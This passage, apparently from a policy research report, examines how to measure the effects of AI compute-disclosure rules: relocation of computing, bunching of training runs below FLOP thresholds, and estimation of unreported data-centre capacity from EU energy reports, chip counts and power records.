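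A disclosure rule has no such quota, but it adds a cost to the computing it covers. If coverage depends on where the computer is, p_L rises and the firm has a slight reason to move its computing elsewhere. If coverage depends on where the developer is legally based, p_L and p_R rise together and the firm gains nothing by moving. The positive estimates for data-transfer laws therefore cannot predict the direction or size of a disclosure rule's effect. The model also doesn't distinguish between chips. Kässi and Lehdonvirta note that a transfer law could bring ordinary computing into the country while firms continued to depend on foreign sites for advanced AI.

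### The GDPR and firms' use of computing

A firm can also respond to regulation by computing less, without moving its computing elsewhere. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measured this with records from a large cloud company. It compared firms that used the company's data centres only in Europe, and were therefore subject to the GDPR, with firms that used them only in the United States. The sample had about 37,000 firms, and the main analysis ran from July 2015 to March 2020.

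The European and American firms followed similar trends before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In the second year afterwards, the European firms' data storage had fallen by about 23% and their computing by about 14% relative to the American firms (differences of 0.26 and 0.15 in logarithms). Usage may still have grown in both places, but more slowly in Europe. The declines were about half as large in the first year, so a study that stopped after 12 months would have missed much of the effect.

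The estimated fall in computing depends on which firms are compared. It is about 15% in the main estimate, which lets firms of different sizes and industries follow different trends, and about 26% without that adjustment. Demirer and colleagues also checked whether firms had switched to another cloud company or to their own machines. They found similar results among firms that used only one cloud company, and among start-ups, which are less likely to own servers.

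Demirer and colleagues' study provides little evidence about relocation because it leaves out firms that were already using data centres in both Europe and America. Those firms could have moved work to America most easily. Among firms that began on one side of the Atlantic, the study found that European firms were no more likely than American ones to start using data centres on both sides.

The GDPR is also far more expensive than a compute-disclosure rule. Demirer and colleagues cite survey estimates that compliance costs from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. The Commerce proposal's paperwork would have cost each company about $67,000 a year. A 15% fall in computing after the GDPR is therefore no reason to expect a similar fall after a disclosure rule.

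### How few treated places limit certainty

Ordinary standard errors become unreliable when only one place has a rule. A company might cancel a gigawatt site there for reasons unrelated to the rule, and without other places that have a rule, researchers cannot estimate from the data how common such events are. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) offers a test for this situation. The test assumes a limit on how much more capacity varies in the place with the rule than in the comparison places, an assumption that could fail if capacity there is volatile.

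Another approach is a placebo test. The researcher pretends that each comparison place adopted the rule and estimates the "effect" there in the same way as for the place that did adopt it (the treated place). If the rule mattered, the treated place's estimate should be more extreme than most of the others. The p-value is the share of places, including the treated one, with an estimate at least as extreme as the treated place's.

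With one treated place and 19 comparison places, the best possible rank is first out of 20, so the p-value cannot be below 1/20, or 0.05, however large the effect or accurate the data. If one comparison place has a larger change, the p-value rises to 0.10. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, describe a study of California's 1988 tobacco programme that compared the state with 38 others. California ranked first, so the p-value was 1/39, or 0.026.

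The test also assumes that every place was equally likely to adopt the policy. Lei and Sudijono calculated that this assumption could be off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction before the tobacco result might lose its significance at the 5% level. The assumption is doubtful for AI rules, since governments with a large AI industry or a habit of regulating technology are probably much more likely to adopt one.

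Lei and Sudijono propose leaving out two places at a time instead of one. The number of reference results then grows with the square of the number of places, which allows smaller p-values. In simulations with the cigarette data, their test could detect large effects at significance levels where the ordinary test could not detect any, and it kept false alarms below the chosen rate.

Adding comparison places lowers the smallest possible p-value, but few countries are suitable. In their second cloud census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found chips suitable for training in only 24 countries. If one of them adopted a rule, using the other 23 as comparisons would give a smallest possible p-value of 1/24, or 0.042. There are more American states, but most have few or no large AI sites.

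### A comparison for the European Union

Between the start of the EU's duty to notify in August 2025 and the start of enforcement in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or make them withdraw a model. The two dates allow a study to separate a response to the duty from a response to the penalties:

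ln Y_ct = α_c + η_t + β₁D_ct + β₂E_ct + ε_ct

- Y_ct is the capacity under construction in place c in quarter t.
- α_c is a constant for each place, and η_t is one for each quarter.
- D_ct is 1 for the EU from the fourth quarter of 2025 and 0 otherwise.
- E_ct is 1 for the EU from the fourth quarter of 2026 and 0 otherwise.
- β₁ is the change after the duty began, and β₂ is the further change after enforcement began.
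- ε_ct is the unexplained part.

The second change may be small even if the Act affects where training capacity is located. The Commission says most of the relevant providers had already signed its code of practice, and that it still prefers dialogue to penalties. The Act's safety duties started on the same dates, so neither coefficient would isolate the effect of disclosure.

The EU's 27 members adopted the rule together and share many of the same economic shocks, so for judging certainty they are closer to one treated place than to 27. Merging them leaves fewer places for a placement test. If six of the 24 countries with suitable chips belong to the EU, 19 places remain and the p-value cannot be below 0.053. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's standard errors have the same problem because they are calculated as if EU countries were independent, although those countries share the GDPR.

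A study could treat the United Kingdom and Switzerland as likely destinations for displaced capacity, and Japan and Canada as more distant comparisons. The United States is a poor comparison, partly because of its size and partly because California's own law took effect in January 2026.

It is too early to run this study. The first full quarter since enforcement began ends in December 2026. Construction usually takes 18 to 24 months, so most of the first sites that companies chose after August 2025 will open between February and August 2027. Most of the first sites chosen after August 2026 will open a year later.

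Even with enough data, the comparison between places should find little effect on location, because the Act still applies to a developer that moves its computers out of the EU. Comparing models could be more useful, since it could detect delayed releases in Europe. The treated group would be models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the comparison group would be those trained with less.

Suppose that before August 2025, large models reached Europe 20 days after their American release and small models 5 days after. If those delays then grew to 50 and 15 days, the estimated effect of the rule would be (50 − 20) − (15 − 5), or 20 days. The estimate would be misleading if developers had kept some models just under the threshold, because the rule would then have put those models in the comparison group.

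## Testing whether developers keep training runs below a threshold

If developers hold training runs just under a disclosure threshold, there should be more runs than expected just below the line and fewer just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and first looked for it in tax data, where reported incomes cluster at points where the tax changes. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) distinguishes kinks, where the tax on each extra pound goes up, from notches, where crossing the line adds a lump sum to the tax bill. A compute threshold is a notch because the duties start as soon as a run crosses it. In Europe, a run of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP brings the same duties as one five times larger, so the runs that developers trim should mostly be those planned just above the line.

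### Measuring the excess

A researcher sorts models into bins by training compute, usually on a logarithmic scale, and fits a smooth curve to the bins well away from the threshold. Extended across the gap, the curve gives the number of models that each bin near the threshold would have held without the rule. In the notation of Hsu (2020), in *Bunching*, a set of lecture slides, the curve is a polynomial, and the excess mass is the actual count minus the fitted one:

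ĉⱼ = β₀ + β₁wⱼ + β₂wⱼ² + … + β_S wⱼ^S

B = Σ (cⱼ − ĉⱼ), summed over the bins just below the threshold

- wⱼ is the position of bin j on the compute scale.
- cⱼ is the number of models in the bin.
- ĉⱼ is the number that the curve predicts without the rule.
- β₀ to β_S are the coefficients of the curve, and S is its degree.
- B is the excess, in models.

The window must be wide enough to include developers who leave themselves a margin below the threshold, but widening it also adds models that would have been that size without the threshold. In tax studies, researchers often choose the window by looking at the chart. With only a few dozen models, that makes it easy to choose a window that fits a chance cluster, so researchers should fix the window in advance and repeat the test with a narrower and a wider one.

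Each run that a developer trims to stay below the threshold leaves one fewer run above it, so the shortfall above should roughly equal the excess below. An excess without a matching shortfall suggests that small models have become more common for some other reason.

When there are few models, a polynomial can fit almost any pattern in the data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds that the distribution of training compute, measured relative to the largest run at the time, has kept a fairly consistent shape since 2010, with a few models near the top and many far below. A researcher could instead use the shape from before October 2023, when no government had a compute threshold in force, as the counterfactual.

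### What companies do at accounting thresholds

The closest precedent comes from European company law. *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) studied private companies in 12 countries from 2003 to 2011. In some of these countries, including Britain and Germany, small companies had to publish only a short balance sheet, while medium-sized companies also had to publish an income statement, which showed competitors how profitable they were. Companies already prepared full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities, so publication added hardly any paperwork.

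The study used 503,666 observations of companies' assets, sales or staff numbers, all within 2% of a size threshold. At least 8% of the companies that would otherwise have been just above a threshold for publishing income statements shrank to get below it. Those that cut their assets reduced them by about 6.5% on average. One common way to reduce assets is to sell unpaid invoices at a discount and repay debt with the proceeds, which would have cost a typical British company near the threshold about 7% to 9% of its annual income.

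Several checks make explanations other than the rules unlikely. When Britain raised its asset threshold from £2.8 million to £3.26 million in 2009, the bunching moved to the new threshold and none remained at the old one. There was no clear bunching at thresholds where the only added requirement was a cash-flow statement. At the income-statement thresholds, the effect became statistically significant only after 2007, when a European directive put company accounts online and competitors no longer had to visit a local registry to read them.

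This is evidence that disclosure rules can affect company size even when the paperwork costs almost nothing. But these companies were hiding their profits from rivals, who could have looked them up once disclosed. In Europe, developers notify the Commission, whose public list of models need not reveal how developers trained them. The 2007 result suggests that a confidential report would cause less bunching than a public one.

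The effect was weaker under American securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed extra duties on companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outside investors. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found no bunching below that threshold before the Act, a modest amount from 2003 to 2009, and virtually none from 2010 to 2015. A test conducted in the first years of an AI rule could likewise detect a reaction that later fades.

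The amount of bunching is not a direct measure of how burdensome a rule is. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) describes a study of similar American thresholds that treats bunching as evidence of cost, because companies have no reason to bunch under a rule that costs them nothing. But a burdensome rule may cause no bunching if staying below the threshold costs companies even more.

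### Models near 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

There seems to be no published bunching test for either AI threshold, but public data allow a rough check. An Epoch AI list from about mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, 25 of them with a numerical estimate of training compute.

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| Probably below 10^25, but possibly above | 22 |
| 1.0–1.2 × 10^25 | 6 |
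| 1.3–2.4 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 2.5–4.9 × 10^25 | 7 |
| 5.0–9.9 × 10^25 | 4 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |
| Above 10^25, no numerical estimate | 8 |

Six models exceed 10^25 by no more than 20%, as many as in the much wider band above them. If developers had been avoiding the European threshold, the range just above it should have been empty. One of the six, Inflection-2.5, is doubtful. Inflection AI said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would put it at 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperforms its predecessor.

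The list cannot show how developers responded to the European duty itself, because it ends before the duty began in August 2025. It is most useful as a baseline for a later comparison. The list also gives no distribution for the 22 uncertain models, so some of them could be clustered just below the threshold.

The estimates show no sign of bunching just below 10^26, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. The nearest estimate below it is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, and the nearest above is a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, for Claude Opus 4. If the 23 models with estimates between 10^25 and 10^26 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about two would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. None do, which is slight evidence against bunching.

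*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. Both forecasts date from spring 2025, but they suggest that a test at 10^26, where California's law applies and New York's soon will, is only now becoming worth trying.

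The problem with the 10^25 FLOP threshold is different. It marked the lower edge of the frontier when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, but it is now 2% of the largest known training run, Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Records are less complete for models further behind the leaders. Epoch AI counted only 156 of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP as notable enough for its main dataset. If coverage drops just below 10^25 FLOP, the missing models could hide a real cluster there.

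### What chance can produce

The median forecasts for 2028 imply about 84 models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 8 would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A researcher might instead find 12, which is 50% more than expected.

If developers choose sizes independently, the number of models in the window follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of separate events with a known average. With an average of 8, chance alone produces 12 or more about 11% of the time. The count would have to reach 14 for that probability to fall below the usual 5% cutoff. If the rule had raised the average from 8 to 12, the count would reach 14 only about a third of the time, so a study would probably miss the effect.

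The expected number is itself an estimate, so a small change in the fitted curve can matter more than the count. If the right figure were 6, the chance of finding 12 or more would be 2%, and if it were 10, the chance would be 30%.

A shortage of models just above the threshold would strengthen the evidence that developers are staying below it. Suppose the curve also predicts 6 models in a window just above 10^26 and the researcher finds only 2. The four missing models match the four extra ones below the threshold. The two windows together hold 14 models, as predicted, but 12 are in the lower window instead of 8. If each model had an 8 in 14 chance of being in the lower window, 12 or more would fall there only about 2.5% of the time.

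### How estimation errors hide a cluster

All this assumes that the researcher knows how much compute each model used. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for nine of the 33 models on its list, and those were mostly worked out from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. It rates its estimates for the other 24 as low-precision or speculative.

The researchers inferred compute from test scores for many models on the list. They fitted a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then used it to estimate compute for the others. To check the method, they hid the true figure for one known model at a time and tried to recover it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Of the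 25 numerical estimates on the list, 12 are within a factor of 2.2 of that threshold.

The next table shows how such errors affect a model whose true compute is 10% below a threshold. It assumes the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero on the logarithmic scale. The last column starts from a true excess of four models.

| Average error | Estimate falls 0–20% below the line | Estimate falls above the line | Excess left in the window |
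|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | 65% | 19% | 2.6 models |
| Factor of 1.5 | 17% | 42% | 0.7 |
| Factor of 2.2 | 9% | 46% | 0.4 |

With the average error of the test-score method, nine-tenths of the cluster falls outside the window, and nearly half of the cluster lands on the other side of the threshold, filling the gap there. A researcher would see a smooth distribution even if all four developers had deliberately stayed under the threshold. The absence of bunching in the public data is therefore weak evidence that nobody is avoiding the thresholds.

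A wider window recovers some of the excess but also counts more ordinary models. Dropping the imprecise estimates is better. DataHub's copy of the database, last updated in March 2026, has fields for the method behind each estimate and for its upper and lower bounds, so a researcher can restrict the test to models with good data. The resulting sample would be much smaller and probably unusual, since developers who publish their parameters and data often also release their models openly.

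Rounding can also create a false cluster. Bernard and colleagues excluded rounded sales and staff figures because they produced spikes at round numbers. Both AI thresholds are powers of ten, and a developer or analyst giving a rough figure is likely to round to one. Inflection-2's reported total, for example, is 10^25.

### Other reasons for smaller runs

Runs may get smaller because large ones tie up chips that developers need for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000. Such a run could have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments.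 These competing needs can explain OpenAI's smaller run without a disclosure rule.

More efficient methods have a similar effect, because a developer can reach the same performance with less compute. In 2025, developers found that reinforcement learning on top of an existing model gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost of a larger pre-training run. A smaller final run does not necessarily mean a smaller computing budget. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training of its models.

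Datasets may also understate the size of a run by counting only pre-training, whereas the European total includes reinforcement learning. A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would exceed the legal threshold but appear below it in such a dataset. The DataHub copy records post-training compute separately, so researchers can add it to pre-training compute where estimates of both exist.

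Developers may also have changed what they publish. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) noted that developers had published no compute figure for most well-known commercial models, and it relied on outside estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The problem seems to have grown. On Epoch AI's list, the eight models without any compute figure all come from OpenAI and Google, and most are newer than the same companies' models that have one. Several are reasoning models, for which the test-score method doesn't work. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and was still the largest known run in September 2026. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, the record should have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, or developers may no longer reveal enough for an estimate.

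Missing reports can look like bunching if developers' decisions to report depend on the size of the run. If developers just above a threshold stop reporting their runs while those just below it continue, the data will show a gap above the threshold even though no run has changed. If the researcher then forces the fitted curve to contain the same total number of models as the data, the curve drops on both sides of the threshold, and there also appears to be an excess of models below it.

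### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern around the line.

| Explanation | Just below the threshold | Just above | Developers the rule does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers trim runs to avoid the rule | More models | Fewer, by about the same number | No change |
| Cost, better methods or a shift to reinforcement learning | No sharp change at the line | No sharp change at the line | Same general shift |
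| Dataset leaves out reinforcement learning | Some models that belong above | Fewer | Same error |
| Developers above the line stop publishing | No real change | Fewer known models | No change |

The last column is the most useful. A researcher can apply difference-in-differences to the excess B, with uncovered developers as the comparison group.

If the excess below 10^25 grew from 1 model to 5 among developers that sell in Europe, and from 0 to 3 among those that do not, the rule would account for only one extra model. The second group is hard to find. It would consist mainly of companies that serve only their home market. Many of these are Chinese, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy, which alone may shrink their training runs.

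California's law allows a comparison within one jurisdiction because its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If those duties cause bunching just below the compute threshold, it should appear mostly among these large developers. Unfortunately, they are also the developers most likely to plan runs far above the threshold.

Researchers can also look for clusters of training runs just below compute levels where no legal duty begins, such as 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Clusters there would suggest that the method finds them everywhere. If the Commission uses its power to change the European threshold, researchers could repeat the British test and see whether the cluster moves to just below the new threshold.

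Even clear bunching below the threshold would reduce training compute only slightly. If four developers each cut a run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the combined reduction would be 10^25 FLOP, or 2% of what xAI used to train Grok 4, and the developers would still have all their chips.

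## Estimating how much capacity goes unreported

A data centre can be missing from official figures even if nobody hid it. Researchers can measure non-reporting by comparing the sites that filed a report with the sites that should have. Concealment is harder to measure because it depends on what the operator knew and intended.

### Why reports go missing

| Reason | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|
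| Late filing | The report arrives after the deadline, so the gap shrinks at the next count |
| Ignorance of the duty | The operator has had no contact with the regulator and files after a reminder |
| Confidentiality | The regulator has the report, but the public version has blanks |
| Dispute over who must report | The site is publicly known, and the operator argues that the rule doesn't cover it |
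| Concealment | The operator knew of the duty, and its statements contradict bills, deliveries or an inspection |

All five look alike in a public database. Telling them apart usually requires the regulator's own files, which show late reports, reminders and claims of exemption.

Even those files may not show whether an operator had to report. The EU's rule on data-centre energy exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection. Landmark Chambers' *The EU data centre regulation* quotes a complaint, made in a consultation response, that it was unclear who decides whether a site qualifies and whether operators may decide for themselves. An operator that wrongly exempts itself has failed to report, but this is concealment only if it knew the exemption did not apply.

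### The EU's energy-reporting rule

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive is the closest real test of a duty to disclose facilities. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report each site's location, power, energy use and water use to a European database. Since 500 kilowatts would run only about 400 H100 chips with their servers, the rule covers sites far below any AI-cluster threshold. Operators had until 15 September 2024 to report on 2023, and the deadline is now 15 May each year, according to the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*.

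The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) says that 770 sites had reported by June 2025. The assessment, which consultants prepared, estimates that the EU had 2,199 data centres, which gives a reporting rate of 35%. For about the same number of reports, the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* puts the rate at 36%, and The Journal puts it at 38%.

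| Country | Estimated sites | Sites reporting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Outside Germany, the rate was only 25%. Such large differences between countries suggest that much of the problem was administrative, since it is unlikely that every operator in six countries independently decided to hide its sites. Estonia did supply figures for three sites, but as ranges that the consultants could not use.

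The European Commission says that Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline for passing on their data and that Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Germany still ended up with the highest reporting rate because the consultants kept adding reports until June 2025, nine months after the deadline. A count in autumn 2024 might have classed much of Germany's data-centre market, the largest in Europe, as non-reporting.

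No country could say exactly how many data centres it had, so authorities could not remind every operator to report. Those who tried often struggled. At a workshop, 75% of the 71 people who answered a question about the reporting system rated it difficult or fairly difficult.

Many sites are also colocation centres, where one company provides the building, power and cooling while its customers own the servers. The building's operator may not know what the servers do, or may have promised to keep it confidential. This is a stronger reason for filing an incomplete report than for filing none. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the organisations behind the assessment, says the problem mainly affects server data and that operators can more easily obtain electricity and water figures, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

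Operators risked little by not reporting. In *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*, the Green Web Foundation said it knew of no consequences for failing to report, although the Commission's assessment mentions penalties in some national systems. Where reporting rules are not enforced, an operator who dislikes them can ignore them and has no need to falsify data.

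### Later rounds and confidential answers

In spring 2026, the European Commission's published analysis still covered only the first round of reporting. Some second-round data is available for the Netherlands, because its government publishes reports with the confidential parts removed. In 2025, 104 Dutch sites reported, 24 more than the year before, according to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). This 30% rise suggests that operators learned of the requirement late more than it suggests concealment, since an operator trying to hide a site would be unlikely to report it a year later. Some of the extra sites may have been new.

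The Dutch reporting rate depends heavily on the list a researcher compares the reports with. Uptime Institute gives three outside counts of Dutch data centres: 289, 194 and 184. The 104 reports equal 36%, 54% and 57% of those counts, respectively.

Uptime Institute found that 27% of the reporting sites, which held 48% of the reported floor space, gave no figures for total and IT energy use. These sites were on average about two and a half times as large as the others, so the share of reports that were incomplete would understate the share of capacity they cover.

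A blank in a public report may also mean that the operator gave the figure to the government in confidence. Investigate Europe's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* traces the EU's confidentiality clause for individual sites to industry lobbying. According to The Journal's sources, the Commission feared that publishing each site's data would discourage operators from reporting at all. Nobody has tested this by comparing reporting rates with and without the clause.

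Lighthouse Reports requested the data in all 27 member states for *Data Centre Silence* (2026). Authorities refused many requests, some because they did not have the information and others because they considered it confidential, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. Only the first reason suggests that a report is missing. The investigation also found public electricity figures for just 44 of the 186 large Dutch sites. Counting the other 142 as non-reporting would be wrong for many of them, since 104 Dutch sites had filed something.

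### Why 36% is not a rate of concealment

The 36% reporting rate does not show how many sites are concealing capacity. The 64% that did not report include late filers, operators who had never heard of the rule and sites too small to be covered. Some operators that did report may have falsified their reports, so the share of sites concealing capacity could also be higher than 64%.

The consultants judged the figures from about 77% of reporting sites to be reliable. Some operators reported more energy for their IT equipment than for the whole building, which is impossible. Such errors are more likely to come from mixed-up units or a faulty meter than from an attempt to deceive.

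The number of eligible sites is also uncertain. The estimate of 2,199 relied mainly on Data Center Map, a directory in which operators list themselves. It can include sites below the 500-kilowatt threshold and omit companies' private data centres, whose owners have no reason to advertise them. Of the 770 reporting sites, only 608 were known to exceed the threshold, partly because Germany's own law starts at 300 kilowatts. If half of the 2,199 sites were eligible, the reporting rate would be 608 out of 1,100, or 55%. *Data centres* (Fabbri, 2026) counts almost 2,800 sites in the EU. If all of those were eligible, the rate would be 22%.

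The share of sites that report is also a poor measure of the share of capacity reported. Suppose a country has ten sites of 100 megawatts and 90 sites of 1 megawatt. If all the large sites and 26 small ones report, the reports cover 36% of sites and 94% of capacity. If 36 small sites report and no large ones do, the reports still cover 36% of sites but only 3% of capacity. For AI training, a few unreported large sites would matter more than hundreds of unreported small server rooms.

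The EU rate is a poor guide to how AI developers would behave. The 2024 US survey went only to companies that the Commerce Department had already identified, so few would have failed to report because they didn't know they had to.

To estimate concealment, a regulator could investigate a random sample of the sites that did not report. If it investigated 100 and found four operators who had knowingly given false answers, the estimate would be 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 10%. If it found none, the true rate could still plausibly be 3%.

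The EU is unlikely to have such results soon. The Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centres on 21 September 2026 (ManagEnergy, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). A July draft left the decision on whether to audit reported data to a review due by the end of 2028 (Linklaters, *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026). Under that draft, reporting sites would receive public labels from August 2027, so outsiders could more easily spot a known site that had not reported.

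### Estimating missing sites from two lists

Investigators can sample only sites they know about. To estimate how many sites nobody has listed, researchers can borrow capture–recapture from ecologists, who use it to count animals. It needs two independently compiled lists, such as a government register and a satellite search like Epoch AI's.

Suppose the register has 50 sites, the satellite search finds 40, and 25 are on both lists. The search found 25 of the 50 registered sites, or half. If it was equally good at finding unregistered sites, its 40 sites are half of the total:

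total = 50 × 40 ÷ 25 = 80.

The two lists together contain 50 + 40 − 25 = 65 different sites, so an estimated 15 are on neither. This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 67 to 92, which corresponds to 2 to 27 unlisted sites.

The researcher also has to match the lists correctly. If five of the 25 shared sites appear under different company names and the researcher misses those matches, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 100. Both lists must also cover the same date and the same kind of site. A satellite search in December will find sites that opened after a register closed in May.

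The method fails most seriously when sites missing from one list tend to be missing from the other. In this invented country, both lists are more likely to include large sites than small ones.

| Sites | True number | On register | Found by satellite | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 |
| Small | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Together | 150 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 80 |

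The combined lists again have 50 and 40 sites, with 25 on both, so the estimate is still 80. But the true number is 150, which leaves 85 sites unlisted instead of 15. The researcher could not detect this error from the combined totals.

Estimating large and small sites separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for small sites depends on a single shared site. If there had happened to be two shared sites, the estimate would have been 50 instead of 100, and if there had been none, the formula would have given no estimate.

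Lists can also influence each other. If the satellite team uses the register to decide where to look and finds ten more registered sites as a result, the search total becomes 50 and the overlap becomes 35. The estimate falls from 80 to 71, although the team has found more sites. If the team instead skips places already on the register, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

An operator who hides a site from the government will probably try to keep it off other lists as well, so two-list estimates are better at measuring ordinary non-reporting than concealment. A third source, such as a grid company's records of large connections, provides a check. In the original example, the estimate implies that 15 of 80 sites, or 19%, are on neither list. If ten of 30 data centres in the grid records, or a third, were on neither, the estimate of 80 would probably be too low.

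The Commission's consultants could not have matched their two sources this way, because they received the reports without names. The Dutch reports are easier to match because, as the Green Web Foundation's *An EED update* notes, they show who filed. The estimated total would be 252 if 80 of the 104 reporting sites were also among the 194 on Data Center Map, and 212 if 95 were. Both figures would probably be too low, since an operator that lists its site in a public directory may also be more willing to report it.

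### Comparing chips sold with chips located

Instead of counting sites, a researcher can start with the chips delivered to a country and subtract those with a known explanation:

unexplained chips = delivered − located − awaiting installation − retired − sent elsewhere.

Suppose a country receives 100,000 chips. Researchers locate 75,000, another 10,000 are awaiting installation, 5,000 have gone to other countries, and none have been retired. That leaves 10,000 unexplained. If the estimate of located chips is off by up to 10%, or 7,500 chips, the true number of unexplained chips could be anywhere from 2,500 to 17,500, which is up to 75% below or above the estimate of 10,000.

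Delays between sale and use can alone produce a large gap between the chips sold and the chips located. World AI capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a three-month delay between sale and operation would mean that about 26% of all capacity ever sold was not yet running. A researcher should therefore compare the chips located today with the total sold up to some months ago.

Epoch AI's data-centre database is missing roughly 54% of the world's operating AI capacity, probably mostly at sites its researchers have not yet found or studied. No law requires owners to tell Epoch AI where their chips are, so this gap does not measure how much capacity owners fail to report.

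Import records can also overstate a country's capacity, because chips can leave again. A Malaysian minister has acknowledged that companies shipped some legally imported GPUs out of the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Those chips would appear in Malaysia's import figures but at no Malaysian site, so a researcher who assumed they were still in the country would wrongly infer that they were in hidden data centres.

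### Comparing declared power with actual power

Electricity records offer another check because the utility collects them whether or not the operator files a report. In June 2025, Malaysian data centres were using 603 megawatts, 47% of the 1,276 megawatts they had declared as their maximum demand (Choy, 2025, *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity*). The country's Energy Commission suspected that companies were reserving power speculatively, without firm customers. The government lowered its forecasts of the capacity needed and wants data centres to use 85% of what they declare.

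Operators had declared more power than they were using, so this gap reflects overreporting rather than concealed capacity. A study that treated declared power as working capacity would have overstated working capacity by a factor of 2.1.

Use can be low without speculation, because new data centres fill up gradually and operators keep spare capacity. In the EU's first round, the median site had 1,287 kilowatts of installed IT power, while median IT energy use was equivalent to an average draw of 614 kilowatts, or 48% of that figure. The comparison with Malaysia is rough, since the EU figure is based on installed equipment and the Malaysian one on declared demand, but a ratio near one-half seems fairly ordinary.

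Unreported capacity is more likely to show up where a site uses more power than it declared, but a national total can hide such a site. If nine sites each declare 100 megawatts and use 40, while a tenth declares 100 and uses 110, total use is 47% of declared demand, the same as the Malaysian figure. Identifying the tenth site would require site-level records.

The EU's consultants ran a similar check by dividing each site's annual energy use by its installed power. This gives the hours the site would need to run at full power to use that much energy, which cannot exceed 8,760, the number of hours in a year. A site that declares 400 kilowatts but uses 5 million kilowatt-hours would need 12,500 hours. It must therefore have understated its power or overstated its energy use, and its true power may be above the reporting threshold. The consultants flagged 183 sites with missing or implausible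 values, some of them far too low. Such a flag is a reason to check the meter and ask the operator, but it does not prove concealment.

### Why power alone cannot give a chip count

Malaysia's planned disclosure law would require operators to report GPU imports and power consumption. Tom's Hardware points out that authorities could use power data to spot suspicious sites but not to work out how many chips are there. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 watts and its B200 at 1,000, but neither always draws that much. Processors, memory, network equipment and cooling also use power.

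The table shows how many chips a site drawing 10 megawatts might hold if the rest of the server equipment adds 74% to each chip's power. Building overhead, which is total power divided by IT power, averaged about 1.2 in the EU data at sites above 10 megawatts and about 1.5 at sites of 2 to 10 megawatts.

| Chip | Full rated power, overhead of 1.5 | 60% of rated power, overhead of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
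| H100 | 5,500 | 11,400 |
| B200 | 3,800 | 8,000 |

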